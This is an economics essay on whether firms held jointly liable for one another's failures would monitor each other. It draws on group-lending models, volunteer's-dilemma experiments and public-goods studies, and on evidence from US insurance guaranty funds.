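People have the least opportunity to free ride when only the weakest effort counts, because a member who slacks off also lowers its own protection. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, reports that theory predicts the least free riding in that case and the most when only the best effort counts. Their experiments, in which players moved one after another, strongly confirmed both predictions.

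Most monitoring probably lies between these cases. In *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects*, Ray, Baland and Dagnelie (2007) studied a group whose members differ only in their shares of what they produce together, and asked which shares would yield the most output after subtracting the cost of effort. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one member's effort can replace another's. It is zero when only the weakest effort counts and infinite when efforts add up. Whenever it is two or less, equal shares are best, and any step towards equality helps. Olson's case for concentrating the stake in one member holds only if the elasticity is above two.

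In the example, an elasticity of exactly two means that each firm studies the dominant firm separately, and a firm that spends *x* million saves the group 20√*x* million, whatever the others do. The next table shows the four firms' combined saving, minus the cost of monitoring, for three ways of dividing the dominant firm's unpaid loss. Each column describes a different kind of monitoring, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

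| How the four firms divide the loss | Efforts add up ($ million) | Elasticity of two ($ million) | Weakest effort counts ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm covers everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 64 | 170 | 16 |
| 25% each | 44 | 175 | 25 |

When efforts add up, one firm with all the liability watches exactly as much as the group would want, and an equal division is the worst of the three. In the other two columns, an equal division is the best and giving one firm all the liability is the worst. The middle column also suggests that moderate inequality can do little harm, since the 40-30-20-10 division achieves 97% of what equal shares would.

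Ray and colleagues point to irrigation schemes in poor countries, where one farmer's blocked channel can undo another's work. Several studies found that where landholdings were more unequal, farmers with more land put in more effort but overall maintenance was worse. Monitoring a firm could turn out the same way if it requires many members to keep watch. If a single thorough audit is enough, having a dominant member to do it is an advantage, unless that member is the firm to be audited.

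### What lending models add

Most models of group lending assume that members are alike, but they help explain what happens as a group grows or its members' fortunes become linked.

Stiglitz thought that members of a large group would hardly bother to monitor, even if they couldn't free ride, because each would lose so little from any one default. The 5% firm is in this position when one of its smaller partners fails. Stiglitz also assumed that a borrower who catches a neighbour gambling can force her to stop, because the lender takes over the project once she is reported. A firm that discovers a rival's carelessness may not be able to stop it. If the firm can only complain, Δ*p* may be close to zero, and then the rest of the formula doesn't matter.

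Armendáriz de Aghion (1999), in *On the design of a credit agreement with peer monitoring*, is less pessimistic about group size. In her model, borrowers who can repay may pretend that they can't. Partners choose how closely to watch one another, and those they catch cheating suffer social sanctions. If the group doesn't repay in full, all its members lose access to credit. Adding a third borrower encourages free riding, because another member might now cover a missing payment, but it also lets two partners share the work of watching the third. A lone watcher must check 75% of the time to catch a cheat 75% of the time, while two who check independently can achieve the same rate by each checking half the time.

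Armendáriz de Aghion argues that larger groups strengthen the motive to watch in another way, because a cheat also refuses to help with the debts of members who really cannot pay. But this gives a group of three a stronger motive than a group of two only when projects fail more than half the time. Suppose projects succeed 80% of the time. In a group of three, a cheat costs a solvent partner half a repayment if the third member can pay, and one and a half if it can't, which averages 0.7 of a repayment. In a group of two, the partner would have to cover a full one. The extra burden is therefore no reason to prefer a large group when disasters are rare. Armendáriz de Aghion also assumes that any one member can repay everybody's debts, and she concedes that this limits her conclusions about size.

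Ahlin (2015), in *The role of group size in group lending*, finds that large groups can make lending fully efficient when borrowers know enough about one another to choose their partners well. Without that knowledge, making the group larger achieves nothing. Members of a compulsory group can't choose their partners.

Armendáriz de Aghion shows that correlated risks, such as those of farmers who all depend on the same rain, can increase monitoring if sanctions are severe enough compared with the cost of monitoring. A farmer with a good harvest can guess that her neighbour had one too, so catching the neighbour in a lie is more likely to save her money. Stiglitz assumed independent risks, but he also thought that correlation would strengthen his case.

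This argument depends on cheating and does not carry over well to accidents. Suppose the dominant firm and the 20% firm use the same flawed component, and half of the disasters that watching could prevent at the dominant firm would bankrupt the 20% firm at the same time. The 20% firm would then pay for the dominant firm in only the other half, so its gain from watching would fall from $40 million to $20 million. It might still watch to learn about its own flaw, but that private benefit would not come from shared liability. If every firm fails at the same time, no firm can pay for the others.

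Armendáriz de Aghion also compares ways of organising monitoring. Members can all watch one another, or they can form a rotating pyramid, taking turns as the one who watches the rest. They can also form a circle, in which each watches only the next, but this invites pairs of members to collude against a third. A rotating pyramid avoids duplicating the fixed costs of monitoring, so it can be the better choice when those costs are high. Otherwise the lender collects more under mutual monitoring, partly because nobody checks on the member at the top of the pyramid. The five firms form a pyramid with the same firm always at the top.

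Watching also has to lead to some kind of punishment. *Joint Liability and Peer Monitoring under Group Lending* finds that free riding outweighs the benefits of a group loan if borrowers deal with each other only once, under conditions that Che, the author, considers plausible. If their projects continue indefinitely, borrowers can credibly punish one another, and group lending can become the better option. But small members may find it expensive to punish a dominant one. If the other four expelled the 50% firm and the 20% firm later failed, the 15% firm would owe $50 billion instead of $18.8 billion.

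In *Monitoring by Peers or by Delegates?*, Conning (2005) models a loan contract that must give each borrower reasons both to run her own project carefully and to watch her partner's. Joint liability can combine these incentives in a way that an outside monitor cannot match, even without assuming that borrowers know more about one another than an outsider could. Joint liability alone isn't enough, so Conning also recommends regular meetings, interim reports, renewals that depend on performance, and staggered loans so that not everyone is in debt at once. Borrowers who collude against the lender only make credit harder to get. Uras, Carli and colleagues (2026) report in *Reviving Joint Liability Contracts* that equal liability can even encourage borrowers to default together. They restored monitoring by making one borrower the leader.

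Field evidence for these models is mixed. *Moral Hazard, Peer Monitoring, and Microcredit* (2010) used an experiment to measure how inclined women in Paraguay were to monitor one another, just before they took out group loans. Over the next six months, borrowers in groups with above-median monitoring were 36% less likely to have trouble repaying. In the Philippines, Karlan and Giné (2008) studied a bank that removed group liability from randomly chosen lending groups. Three years later, defaults had not risen, and the groups had grown.

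The two findings are compatible. Groups that monitor closely may repay better even if joint liability is not what makes them monitor, and a bank may be able to monitor borrowers itself. The Philippine result casts more doubt on the idea that imposing liability creates monitoring, because the study tested the effect of liability directly. But the groups in that study had already screened their members, and the loans were small enough for a bank to supervise.

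## Do unequal groups leave the policing to their strongest member?

In the five-firm example, the dominant firm watches its smaller partners because no other firm would gain enough to pay for the work alone. If watching cost less, several firms might each be willing to pay, and each would have a reason to wait for another to do it. Suppose watching the 10% firm cost $20 million and saved the dominant firm $55.6 million and the 20% firm $22.2 million. Either firm would gain by paying for it, but would gain more if the other paid.

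Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. One member's effort is enough for the whole group, but each member would rather someone else made it. Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s, called the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

### Why equals wait for one another

Suppose every member of a group of *n* gains *U* if at least one of them acts, and each member who acts loses *K*, which is less than *U*. A member who acts gets *U* − *K*, while one who waits gets *U* if somebody else acts and nothing otherwise. The group would do best if exactly one member acted, but equal members who can't talk to each other have no way to choose which one.

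If they all behave alike, each acts with some probability *p*, and in equilibrium *p* leaves every member indifferent between acting and waiting. The chance that none of the other *n* − 1 members acts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, so

*U* − *K* = *U* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹],

which gives

*p* = 1 − (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

If acting costs a member half of what it brings each member (*K*/*U* = 0.5), each member acts 50% of the time in a group of two but 16% of the time in a group of five. The chance that at least one member acts falls from 75% to 58%, and it approaches 50% as the group grows. This happens because the chance that all the *other* members fail to act is *K*/*U* whatever the group's size, while each member is less likely to act in a larger group.

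If firms B and C each saved $350,000 when either spent $300,000 on watching firm A, each would watch with a probability of one in seven, and A would go unwatched 73% of the time. Adding members does further harm in a mutual liability group because each member's share of the liability shrinks, so *U* falls too.

### Why theory picks the strongest

If two unequal members each gain 50 when somebody acts, but acting costs the strong one 25 and the weak one 35, there is still an equilibrium in which both act at random. Surprisingly, the strong member acts less often in it, 30% of the time compared with 50% for the weak member. This is because each member's probability of acting has to leave the other indifferent between acting and waiting, and the weak member, whose cost is higher, is willing to act only if the strong one is fairly unlikely to. With one strong and four weak members at the same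 costs, no equilibrium exists in which everyone acts at random, since the strong member would have to act with a negative probability.

Theorists therefore expect a different outcome, in which the strong member always acts and the others never do. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, note that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players choose between equilibria, a leading one, predicts this outcome. The outcome is also evolutionarily stable, meaning that once a population has settled on it, a few members trying something else will not dislodge it. He, Wang and Li (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma*, give the example of a company that punishes another for breaking a cartel's agreed price.

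The weak member will act only if it thinks the strong one has less than a 30% chance of acting, while the strong member will act unless it thinks the weak one has more than a 50% chance. If both are unsure, the weak member is the first to hold back, and the strong one then has to act. In the $20 million example, the 20% firm would pay only if it put the dominant firm's chance of paying below 10%, while the dominant firm would pay unless it put the 20% firm's chance above 64%. Adding more weak members should make no difference, because the strong one does not rely on them.

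### A thief and two or five victims

Przepiorka and Diekmann tested these predictions on 252 students in Zurich. In each round, one student could steal 50 points from each of two or five others. Any victim could then pay to recover everyone's money. The price was 25 points for any victim in a group of equals. In unequal groups, it was 25 for one victim and 35 for the rest. The computer shuffled groups and roles after every round, so nobody could build a reputation or retaliate. For the first 15 rounds, which supply the main results, a thief who was caught only had to give the money back.

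| How often a victim punished a theft | Two victims | Five victims |
|---|---|---|
| Equals, predicted | 50% | 16% |
| Equals, observed | 47% | 24% |
| Strong member, predicted | 100% | 100% |
| Strong member, observed | 88% | 73% |
| Strong member, last five of the 15 rounds | 90% | 84% |

Individual equals punished less often in larger groups, much as the theory predicts, but thieves got away no more often with five equal victims than with two. At the rates in the table, two people who each independently punish 47% of thefts will together punish about 72% of them, and five who each punish 24% will punish about 75%. Larger groups of equals did waste more, because several victims more often paid to punish the same theft when one would have been enough. This is a milder failure than the theory implies, at least when punishing costs half of what it recovers.

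In unequal groups, the weak members hardly ever punished anyone, and thieves got away less often than they did among equals, whether there were two victims or five. Contrary to the prediction, the strong member punished less reliably in the larger groups, but by the last five rounds the gap had shrunk from 15 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. Przepiorka and Diekmann suspect that students in the larger groups took a while to notice that one of them could punish more cheaply. They had not predicted this recovery, and they call for further experiments to confirm it.

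An older field experiment that they cite had a similar result. Passers-by heard somebody fall from a ladder. Students were less likely to help if another person was present, but trained nurses with someone else present were as likely to help as students who were alone.

### Punishing at a loss

Diekmann and Przepiorka published evidence in 2013 that when punishing costs some members less than others, the strongest member becomes the punisher. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (2015), they tested whether that member would still punish at a financial loss. They put 216 students in groups of one potential thief and three potential victims. In some groups, punishing cost the strong member 25 points and the weak members 35, and recovered 50, as before. In others it cost the strong member 55 and the weak members 65, so even the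 strong member lost 5 points. They compared each type of group with one in which all the potential victims had the strong member's cost. In the second half of the experiment, a thief also paid a fine of 60 points if anyone punished the theft.

| Group | Thefts punished | Thefts punished by exactly one victim | Students who stole when a fine was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pays, unequal costs | 81% | 66% | 21% |
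| Punishing pays, equal costs | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| Punishing loses money, unequal costs | 60% | 53% | 41% |
| Punishing loses money, equal costs | 44% | 35% | 63% |

So the strong member acted at a loss, and did so far more often than its weaker partners. In the unequal groups, two of the three victims faced higher costs than anyone in the equal groups, and none faced lower costs. Raising two members' costs still made the group better at policing, apparently because it showed everyone whose job it was.

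However, the loss was only five points, or about six US cents, and some people will pay that much for the satisfaction of punishing a thief. Przepiorka and Diekmann say it is still unclear how far a cost advantage motivates the strong member and how far it merely singles out one member to do the punishing.

These experiments also varied only the cost of acting. In a mutual liability group, the strongest member is usually the one with the largest liability share, so its strength comes from having more to gain. In theory, the choice between acting and waiting depends only on *K*/*U*, so a member that pays 35 to gain 70 is in the same position as one that pays 25 to gain 50. But Diekmann and Przepiorka noted in 2015 that nobody had yet tested whether people would respond to unequal benefits as they do to unequal costs.

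### Better terms for one borrower

Research on group loans is closer to that case. Carli and Uras (2017), in *Joint-liability with endogenously asymmetric group loan contracts*, argue that a lender should give one borrower better terms than the other, even if the two are identical.

In their model, each of two borrowers chooses between a good project, which succeeds with probability *p*, and a bad one, which succeeds with a lower probability *p*ᵦ but gives the borrower a private benefit that the lender cannot touch. A borrower can pay ψ to monitor her partner, which forces the partner to choose the good project. If both projects succeed, she keeps an amount *k* after repaying her loan. If only hers succeeds, the lender takes everything she has earned. She therefore gains from monitoring if

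(her own chance of success) × (*p* − *p*ᵦ) × *k* > ψ.

A borrower's chance of success is *p* if her partner monitors her, but only *p*ᵦ if not, because she will then choose the bad project. Someone who will probably fail has little reason to care whether her partner succeeds, so each borrower has more reason to monitor if the other does too.

Suppose *p* is 85%, *p*ᵦ is 41%, each loan is 1 and monitoring costs 0.19. For monitoring to be worthwhile, a borrower must keep at least 0.51 if her partner monitors her and at least 1.05 if her partner does not. If the lender lets both keep slightly more than 0.51, each will monitor only if she expects the other to, so it is possible that neither will. If the lender lets one of them, the leader, keep slightly more than 1.05, monitoring becomes her dominant strategy, meaning that it is worthwhile whatever her partner does. The partner can then expect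 to be monitored, so 0.51 is enough to make her monitor too. The leader's better terms cost the lender about 0.39 per pair of loans on average, but they rule out the outcome in which nobody monitors.

A strong member has opposite effects in the two models. In the volunteer's dilemma, its reliability lets the others do less. In Carli and Uras's model, it gives the other borrower a reason to work, and that borrower also watches the leader, whereas no one watches the dominant firm in the five-firm example. The models differ because each borrower in Carli and Uras's model is the only one who can watch her partner.

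Carli, Suetens and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric group loan contracts*, tested the idea on 128 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Each student played 20 rounds as a borrower, some with a new partner every round and others with the same partner throughout. The students chose only whether to monitor. The researchers set the payoffs on the assumption that students would then pick the project that suited them best.

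| Who monitors | Equal terms: first borrower, second borrower | Unequal terms: leader, partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5, 5 | 9, 5 |
| Only the first borrower or leader | 8, 4.5 | 10, 4.5 |
| Only the second borrower or partner | 4.5, 8 | 6, 8 |
| Neither | 8.5, 8.5 | 9.5, 8.5 |

On average, students monitored 16% of the time under equal terms and 67% under unequal terms. Among those who changed partners, both borrowers monitored in 3% of cases under equal terms and 66% under unequal terms. In the model, the lender would lose 0.215 under equal terms and earn 0.099 under unequal terms. The borrowers earned about €7.60 on average under equal terms and €0.40 less under unequal terms, a difference that was only marginally significant.

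This effect is large, but the partner bears most of the cost of the improvement. Two borrowers on equal terms get 8.5 each if neither monitors and only 5 each if both do, so the students who didn't monitor were doing well at the lender's expense. When unequal terms lead both borrowers to monitor, the leader gets 9 and the partner gets 5.

Even on unequal terms, both borrowers do better if neither monitors. Among students who kept the same partner, neither monitored 29% of the time, against 6% among those who changed partners. This looks like collusion, although Carli and colleagues are reluctant to compare the two groups because the students in them were rather different. Members of a mutual liability group would have less to gain from not monitoring each other if they had to pay for the resulting losses. If the losses were so large that victims or taxpayers would bear most of them, the members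 would be in much the same position as the students.

Several of the same researchers tested the idea in Bolivia, where they planned to recruit 400 clients of a microfinance lender. *A Lab-in-the Field Experiment on Incentivized Group Leaders* (Carli, 2024) describes two games that the clients played with cards, without real loans. In one, they chose between safe and risky projects, and in the other they could hide a success to avoid repaying. Random seating decided who led, and the leader paid a lower interest rate only if both borrowers succeeded or repaid.

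In a 2025 version of their results, Uras and colleagues report that unequal terms raised monitoring by 17–20% in both games. That is much less than the 51-point rise among the Tilburg students, but these participants borrow to earn their living. In the 2026 version, they also report that repayment rose and that the effects were largest among borrowers who considered joint liability acceptable. Firms may not share that attitude if a legislature imposes liability on them against their will.

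Leaders seem to matter in real lending groups too. Carli and colleagues cite studies from Burkina Faso and Eritrea in which groups with better leaders repaid more reliably. They also cite a study of online crowdfunding in which paying leaders unconditionally did not improve repayment. This fits the model, in which the leader's reward depends on her partner's success.

### When every contribution counts

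In other experiments, inequality has looked harmful. Most of them use a linear public-goods game, in which each token a player contributes gives everyone in the group the same fraction of a token, however many tokens others have given. With three players and a return of half a token each, contributing one token produces 1.5 tokens for the group but leaves the giver half a token worse off. No single player can provide the whole public good in this game.

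*Playing nice in the sandbox* cites several such experiments in which people contributed less when some had more money than others. One possible reason is that the poorer players expected the richer ones to give more, but the richer ones didn't. In *Heterogeneous Reactions to Heterogeneity in Returns from Public Goods*, Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2013) found that people also gave less on average when they benefited unequally, although the inequality hardly changed how they responded to what others gave.

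The overall evidence is more mixed. *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations* (Reuben and Riedl, 2013) lists seven earlier studies of unequal wealth. Three found that it lowered contributions, two that it raised them and two that it made no difference. In the paper's own experiment, 210 students played ten rounds in fixed groups of three. When they could not punish one another, every kind of group drifted towards free riding, and the equal groups gave slightly less than the unequal ones.

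Other students could pay one token to take three from another player, and their groups differed more:

- In equal groups, players gave 16.2 of their 20 tokens on average.
- In groups where one player had 40 tokens, that player gave 28.3 and the others gave 15.4 each. The rich player therefore paid 48% of the cost and received a third of the benefit, which is exploitation in Olson's sense.
- In groups where one player received 0.75 per token and the others 0.5, that player gave 14.6 and the others 12.2. The player with the largest stake received 43% of the benefit but paid only 37% of the cost.

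The last kind of group most resembles one with unequal liability shares, and it had the lowest contributions of the three. Reuben and Riedl found no significant difference between how much the players with the largest stake punished and how much the others did, so the players with the most at stake did not take over the policing.

They attribute part of the trouble to disagreement about what is fair. In a separate survey of 225 students, they asked how much two players should give if the third had given less than the maximum. For equal groups, 74% of the answers were equal contributions. For groups with unequal benefits, no rule accounted for more than 29% of the answers, and players in the experiment tended to enforce whichever rule suited them. But Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, sorted people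 by their views on fair contributions and found that groups could cooperate even when their members disagreed.

The player with 0.75 per token still lost money on every token it gave. Reuben and Riedl's earlier *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* (2008) removed this difference from the volunteer's dilemma. One player in each unequal group received 1.5 tokens for every token given, and so gained by contributing everything, whatever the others did. These groups, which are privileged in Olson's sense, gave more than ordinary groups when nobody could punish, but not when punishment was possible. The privileged players punished rather haphazardly, and the others barely increased their contributions afterwards.

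A strong member therefore helps most when it can do the whole job alone. In Zurich, one victim's 25 points recovered the whole group's money, but in a privileged group, the strong player's 20 tokens could not replace the 40 that the others held. *Playing nice in the sandbox* cites a similar argument by the economists Pranab Bardhan and Jeff Dayton-Johnson, who think Olson's claim about rich members holds only in some conditions, such as when a project has large start-up costs.

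Stronger members can still do more of the policing in a linear game if their strength is in punishing. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) gave some players more effective punishments than others. Controlling for average effectiveness, they found that these groups cooperated as well as groups with equal powers. The stronger players punished more, contributed about as much as the weaker ones and earned more.

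The volunteer's dilemma is therefore the better guide for a mutual liability group when one good audit is enough. If every member has to hand over its own accident data or lend its own engineers, the linear experiments are more relevant, and having a dominant member may not help much.

### From students to firms

Carli and colleagues defend the use of students by arguing that a policy that fails under ideal conditions will most likely fail in the field too. This is a good reason to begin in a laboratory, but a policy that succeeds there could still fail in the field. The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to firms than their size.

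Firms probably resemble the theory's self-interested players more than students do, so it is plausible that a dominant firm would monitor its partners if doing so saved it money. For the same reason, the results on students punishing at a loss are less useful for predicting what firms would do. Students paid six cents for the satisfaction of punishing someone, but a manager who has to justify a budget to shareholders may be unable to spend millions on it.

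Firms would also know much less than the participants did. The students in Zurich could see every theft, and their instructions told them who could punish most cheaply. In Tilburg, monitoring always worked. A firm would have to guess how much its rivals save by monitoring, find out whether they do it, and detect a danger that the offender may be hiding. Even with full instructions, the larger groups in Zurich seem to have needed about ten rounds before they relied on their strongest member. Firms could learn from seeing who pays for inspections each year, but a disaster could happen in the meantime.

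Evidence from real loans is another reason for caution. Besides the Philippine trial that removed group liability from existing groups, *Group versus Individual Liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) reports a second trial, in which a bank entered new villages and randomly assigned each one group or individual liability. Default rates did not differ there either. Borrowers in both trials still held weekly meetings, so some peer pressure may have remained without group liability. Neither trial gave one borrower better terms, so neither tests Carli and Uras's remedy.

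Finally, the thief in Zurich was never the strong member, because the computer chose the thief first and strength mattered only among the victims. If the strongest member of a real group misbehaves, the job of punishing it passes to the next strongest. When the remaining members are all alike, they face the volunteer's dilemma among equals, where each of five victims acted only 24% of the time. They might also fear revenge, which the Zurich students could ignore because their groups broke up after every round. Reuben and Riedl mention a later experiment in which players could strike back at those who had punished them. Groups with unequal benefits struck back more than groups of equals, and they earned less as a result.

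## What did large insurers do when they were liable for failed rivals?

American insurers have been paying for one another's failures since about 1970, with much more at stake than the students in Zurich had. An insurer that wants to pay less can try to keep its rivals from failing, do less business in places where it would have to pay, or try to change the rules so that someone else pays.

State law imposed this arrangement on insurers. In the late 1960s, a federal initiative threatened to create a national guaranty scheme like the one for bank deposits. State regulators feared a federal takeover of their work, so their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), proposed a model law for state funds. By the early 1970s, about three-quarters of the states had adopted something close to it (Bohn and Hall, *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, 1999). An insurer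 must join the fund to get a licence, and the other members cannot turn it away.

### From liquidation to tax credit

When an insurer gets into financial trouble, its home state's insurance department first tries to save it. The department may take control of the company and run it under a court's supervision, which is called rehabilitation. If that fails, the court orders liquidation. A liquidator sells the company's assets, and the guaranty fund in each state where the insurer sold policies takes over the claims there, usually up to about $300,000 per claimant.

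A failed insurer's assets seldom cover much of what it owes. *Insurance Guaranty Funds* (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that liquidators hand over only 33 cents for every dollar of assets an insurer had before it failed. Each guaranty fund bills the surviving insurers in its state for the rest, according to the premiums they wrote in the year or two before the liquidation.

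Suppose a failed insurer owes $400 million in covered claims and its assets yield $100 million, leaving the fund $300 million short. If the surviving insurers write $5 billion of premiums a year and the largest writes $2 billion, the largest owes $120 million. A small insurer with $100 million of premiums owes $6 million. Under an annual cap of 2% of premiums, the largest pays at most $40 million a year and the small one at most $2 million, so both take three years to pay. In a state with a tax offset, they then deduct some or all of what they paid from their premium taxes.

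This formula rewards an insurer for shrinking but not for taking care. If the largest insurer had collected $500 million less in premiums in the year used to set its share, and rivals had picked up the customers, it would owe $90 million instead of $120 million. After the liquidation, it can no longer reduce the total it owes, but its annual cap falls if it sells less. With $1.5 billion of premiums, it would pay $30 million a year for four years.

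### Did insurers police one another?

A surviving insurer can press state insurance departments, which supervise the industry, to enforce their rules more strictly, but it has no power to inspect a rival's books or stop it from taking risks. A guaranty fund gets involved only after a company has failed, although member insurers sit on its board. *Why the life insurance industry did not face an "S&L-type" crisis* (Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan, 1993) treats pressure on regulators as a form of monitoring. It suggests that this pressure helped life insurers avoid the fate of the savings and loan associations, American mortgage lenders, hundreds of which failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. It also gives several other reasons, including the insurers' larger capital and smaller exposure to interest rates.

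How hard an insurer presses should depend on how much of the cost it will bear. By the end of 1992, 39 states let life insurers deduct assessments from their taxes. Brewer and colleagues cite a study of the assessments that life and health insurers paid in 1990, which found that state taxpayers bore 73.6% of the cost, federal taxpayers 8.9% and the insurers' owners 17.5%. A refund on that scale would end monitoring in the five-firm example. The dominant firm's gain from monitoring the 20% firm would fall from $62.5 million a year to about $11 million, less than a quarter of what the monitoring costs.

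If liability makes insurers restrain one another, life insurers should be safer in states without tax credits, where their rivals have more to lose. Brewer and colleagues reported in 1993 that insurers in those states did hold safer portfolios, and they called this strong evidence for self-monitoring. Their later paper, *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem* (Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan, 1996), however, found mixed results. Where taxpayers did not pay for failures, life insurers' portfolios had less overall stock-market risk, but the insurers held more risky assets as well as more capital. The extra capital presumably more than offset the riskier investments.

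This is the best evidence that shared liability made insurers more careful, but it is indirect, because nobody observed an insurer complaining to a regulator about a rival. States that refuse to refund insurers may also have stricter regulators, which would produce the same pattern even if insurers did nothing to help regulators.

The 1996 paper also found that larger life insurers took less risk, as did those with more valuable franchises, meaning more future profit to lose. In this industry, at least, the largest member may need the least monitoring, which matters because the other members have little reason to monitor it.

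Evidence from property and liability insurers is less encouraging. States created their guaranty funds at different times between 1969 and 1982, which makes it easier to separate the funds' effect from that of other events in a given year. Mayers, Lee and Smith (1996), in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, found that insurers' asset portfolios became riskier after states created the funds. The increase was significant only for stock insurers, which belong to shareholders. Shareholders keep the profits if a risky investment succeeds, and can leave much of the loss to the fund if it fails. Mutual insurers belong to their policyholders, who have less to gain from such investments because they put their own cover at risk.

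If the new liability had made insurers monitor one another effectively, risk should have fallen. They may still have done some monitoring, but something else may have outweighed its effect. The obvious candidate is that customers stopped caring whether their insurer was sound, since the fund would pay their claims anyway.

Guaranty funds seem to have weakened customers' vigilance only in part. Deng, Leverty and colleagues (2025), in *Market discipline and government guarantees*, compared business that the funds cover with business that they don't. Overall, the guarantee made little difference to how strongly customers reacted to an insurer's risk. The exception was when the rating agency A.M. Best downgraded an insurer from A−, a key threshold. Growth in uncovered business then fell relative to growth in covered business, by as much as 14.9% for commercial insurers. Grace, Kamiya and colleagues,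 in *Market Discipline and Guaranty Funds in Life Insurance*, found that customers became somewhat less vigilant after 16 states created life insurance funds, especially customers of companies with low ratings. The guarantee therefore seems to weaken vigilance most where an insurer is already shaky, which is also where its rivals would have most reason to step in.

### What failing insurers got away with

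Bohn and Hall examined 135 property and liability insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995. They expected a company close to failure to sell as many policies as it could. Selling a policy is much like taking out a loan, because the insurer receives the premium now and pays claims later. An ordinary lender would charge a failing company a high rate of interest, but a customer protected by a guaranty fund has no need to demand extra compensation for the risk.

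More than a third of the failed insurers had increased their premiums by over 50%, after inflation, in the two years before the year they failed. Among 540 solvent insurers of similar size, the proportion was less than half that. The fast-growing failures also moved into types of insurance where claims take years to arrive, such as liability cover for drivers. Those types rose from 31% to 70% of their premiums over the two years. Among the slower-growing failures, the share hardly changed.

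These companies' rivals had a reason to object, since they would have to pay if the companies failed, and they could probably see what was happening. A company that grows by half in two years takes many of its customers from other insurers, most likely by charging too little. (Christopher McGhee, a reinsurance specialist who commented on the paper, thought such price-cutting likely.) Yet resolving a failed insurer cost 100–120% of the assets it had before it failed, three to four times the figure for banks and similar lenders. The cost would probably have been lower if other insurers had been spotting trouble early and getting regulators to act.

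Bohn and Hall acknowledge that the gambling might have happened even without guaranty funds, because many people who buy car insurance want the cheapest policy the law allows and never think about whether the company will survive. McGhee makes the same point and adds that in about half the states, insurance agents could not legally tell customers that the funds existed.

### The inspector already at work

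This does not rule out monitoring in other mutual liability groups, because every state already has regulators who monitor insurers. They collect annual accounts, usually audit each company every three years, and can ask a court to take over one that is failing. An insurer that monitored its rivals would duplicate this work without the legal powers that make it useful.

State examiners seem to have some effect. In Bohn and Hall's sample of failures, insurers were less likely to have grown very fast if their home state spent more on regulation or employed more examiners per company. A 10% increase in the number of examiners was associated with about a 2% lower chance of fast growth. The true effect could be larger, because states with riskier insurers may hire more examiners.

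Guaranty funds are therefore a weak test of whether firms would watch one another in an industry without inspectors. Caps and tax credits weaken the test further by reducing what a member can save by watching the others. Guaranty funds are a better test of what happens when firms have liability without control. McGhee contrasted them with reinsurers, which insure other insurers by contract. A reinsurer can usually review the arrangement every year, ask for information that is not public, and change the terms or leave. Members of a guaranty fund have no such rights over one another. An insurer can reduce its share of the liability only by selling less in the state, and can avoid it only by leaving.

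### Leaving before the bill arrives

Abramson and colleagues looked for this response in home insurance, using 48 insurers that failed between 2000 and 2016. For each failure, they identified the solvent insurers that operated in the same states and would have to pay. They then compared what each solvent insurer did in those states with what it did that same year in states where the failed company had sold nothing. A general problem at the insurer, such as a shortage of capital, therefore could not explain the result.

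The analysis covers two periods. The first runs from the first signs of distress until liquidation, and during it survivors can still reduce their eventual bills by selling less. The second begins at liquidation, when they can only postpone payment. The table gives the change in premiums in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes but not for large ones; the largest figure, 32.6, is a fall of about 28%. It also gives the change in the proportion of insurers selling nothing in the state, in percentage points.

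| Failures or states studied | Premiums before liquidation | Premiums after liquidation | Exit before liquidation | Exit after liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −6.5 | −10.5 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| States that bill after a failure | −9.6 | −15.3 | +1.2 | +1.9 |
| New York, which collects in advance | −0.4* | −0.5* | +0.1* | +0.3* |
| States with a tax offset | −6.2 | −5.8 | −0.2* | 0.0* |
| States without a tax offset | −16.9 | −32.6 | +3.4 | +5.0 |
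| Failures that a natural disaster caused | −12.1 | −18.7 | +1.8 | +3.0 |
| Failures with other causes | −7.9 | −13.0 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| States that the disaster missed | −8.5 | −10.7 | −0.4* | +0.9 |

(An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically different from zero.)

Hurricanes both bankrupt insurers and frighten the surviving ones. That probably explains some of the withdrawal, since it was larger after failures that a disaster had caused. But insurers also cut back after failures that had nothing to do with the weather. After disasters, they cut back even in states that the disaster had missed, if the failed company had customers there. Wisconsin's insurers learn nothing from a Florida hurricane about the risk of insuring a house in Wisconsin, but they still have to pay if the hurricane bankrupts a company that sold policies in their state.

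Abramson and colleagues compared states that refund assessments through the tax system with states that don't. Premiums fell far more in states without refunds, and insurers left altogether only in those states. This counts against the possibility that households bought less insurance because a failure had shaken their trust. Insurers have less to lose where they can get a refund, but households have no reason to care how the state taxes insurers.

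This comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because the group without an offset includes Florida and California, which insurers have had many other reasons to leave. Repeating the comparison without those two states would show how much of the difference remains.

As a separate check, Abramson and colleagues compared neighbourhoods on either side of a state border, which face much the same weather, using federal data for 2018 to 2022. Before a liquidation, cancellations rose by 1.1 percentage points more on the side where insurers expected a bill, which is about a fifth of the average cancellation rate of 5.7%. The data cover only five affected states, and the effect after liquidation was smaller and not significant.

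### Why a survivor would turn customers away

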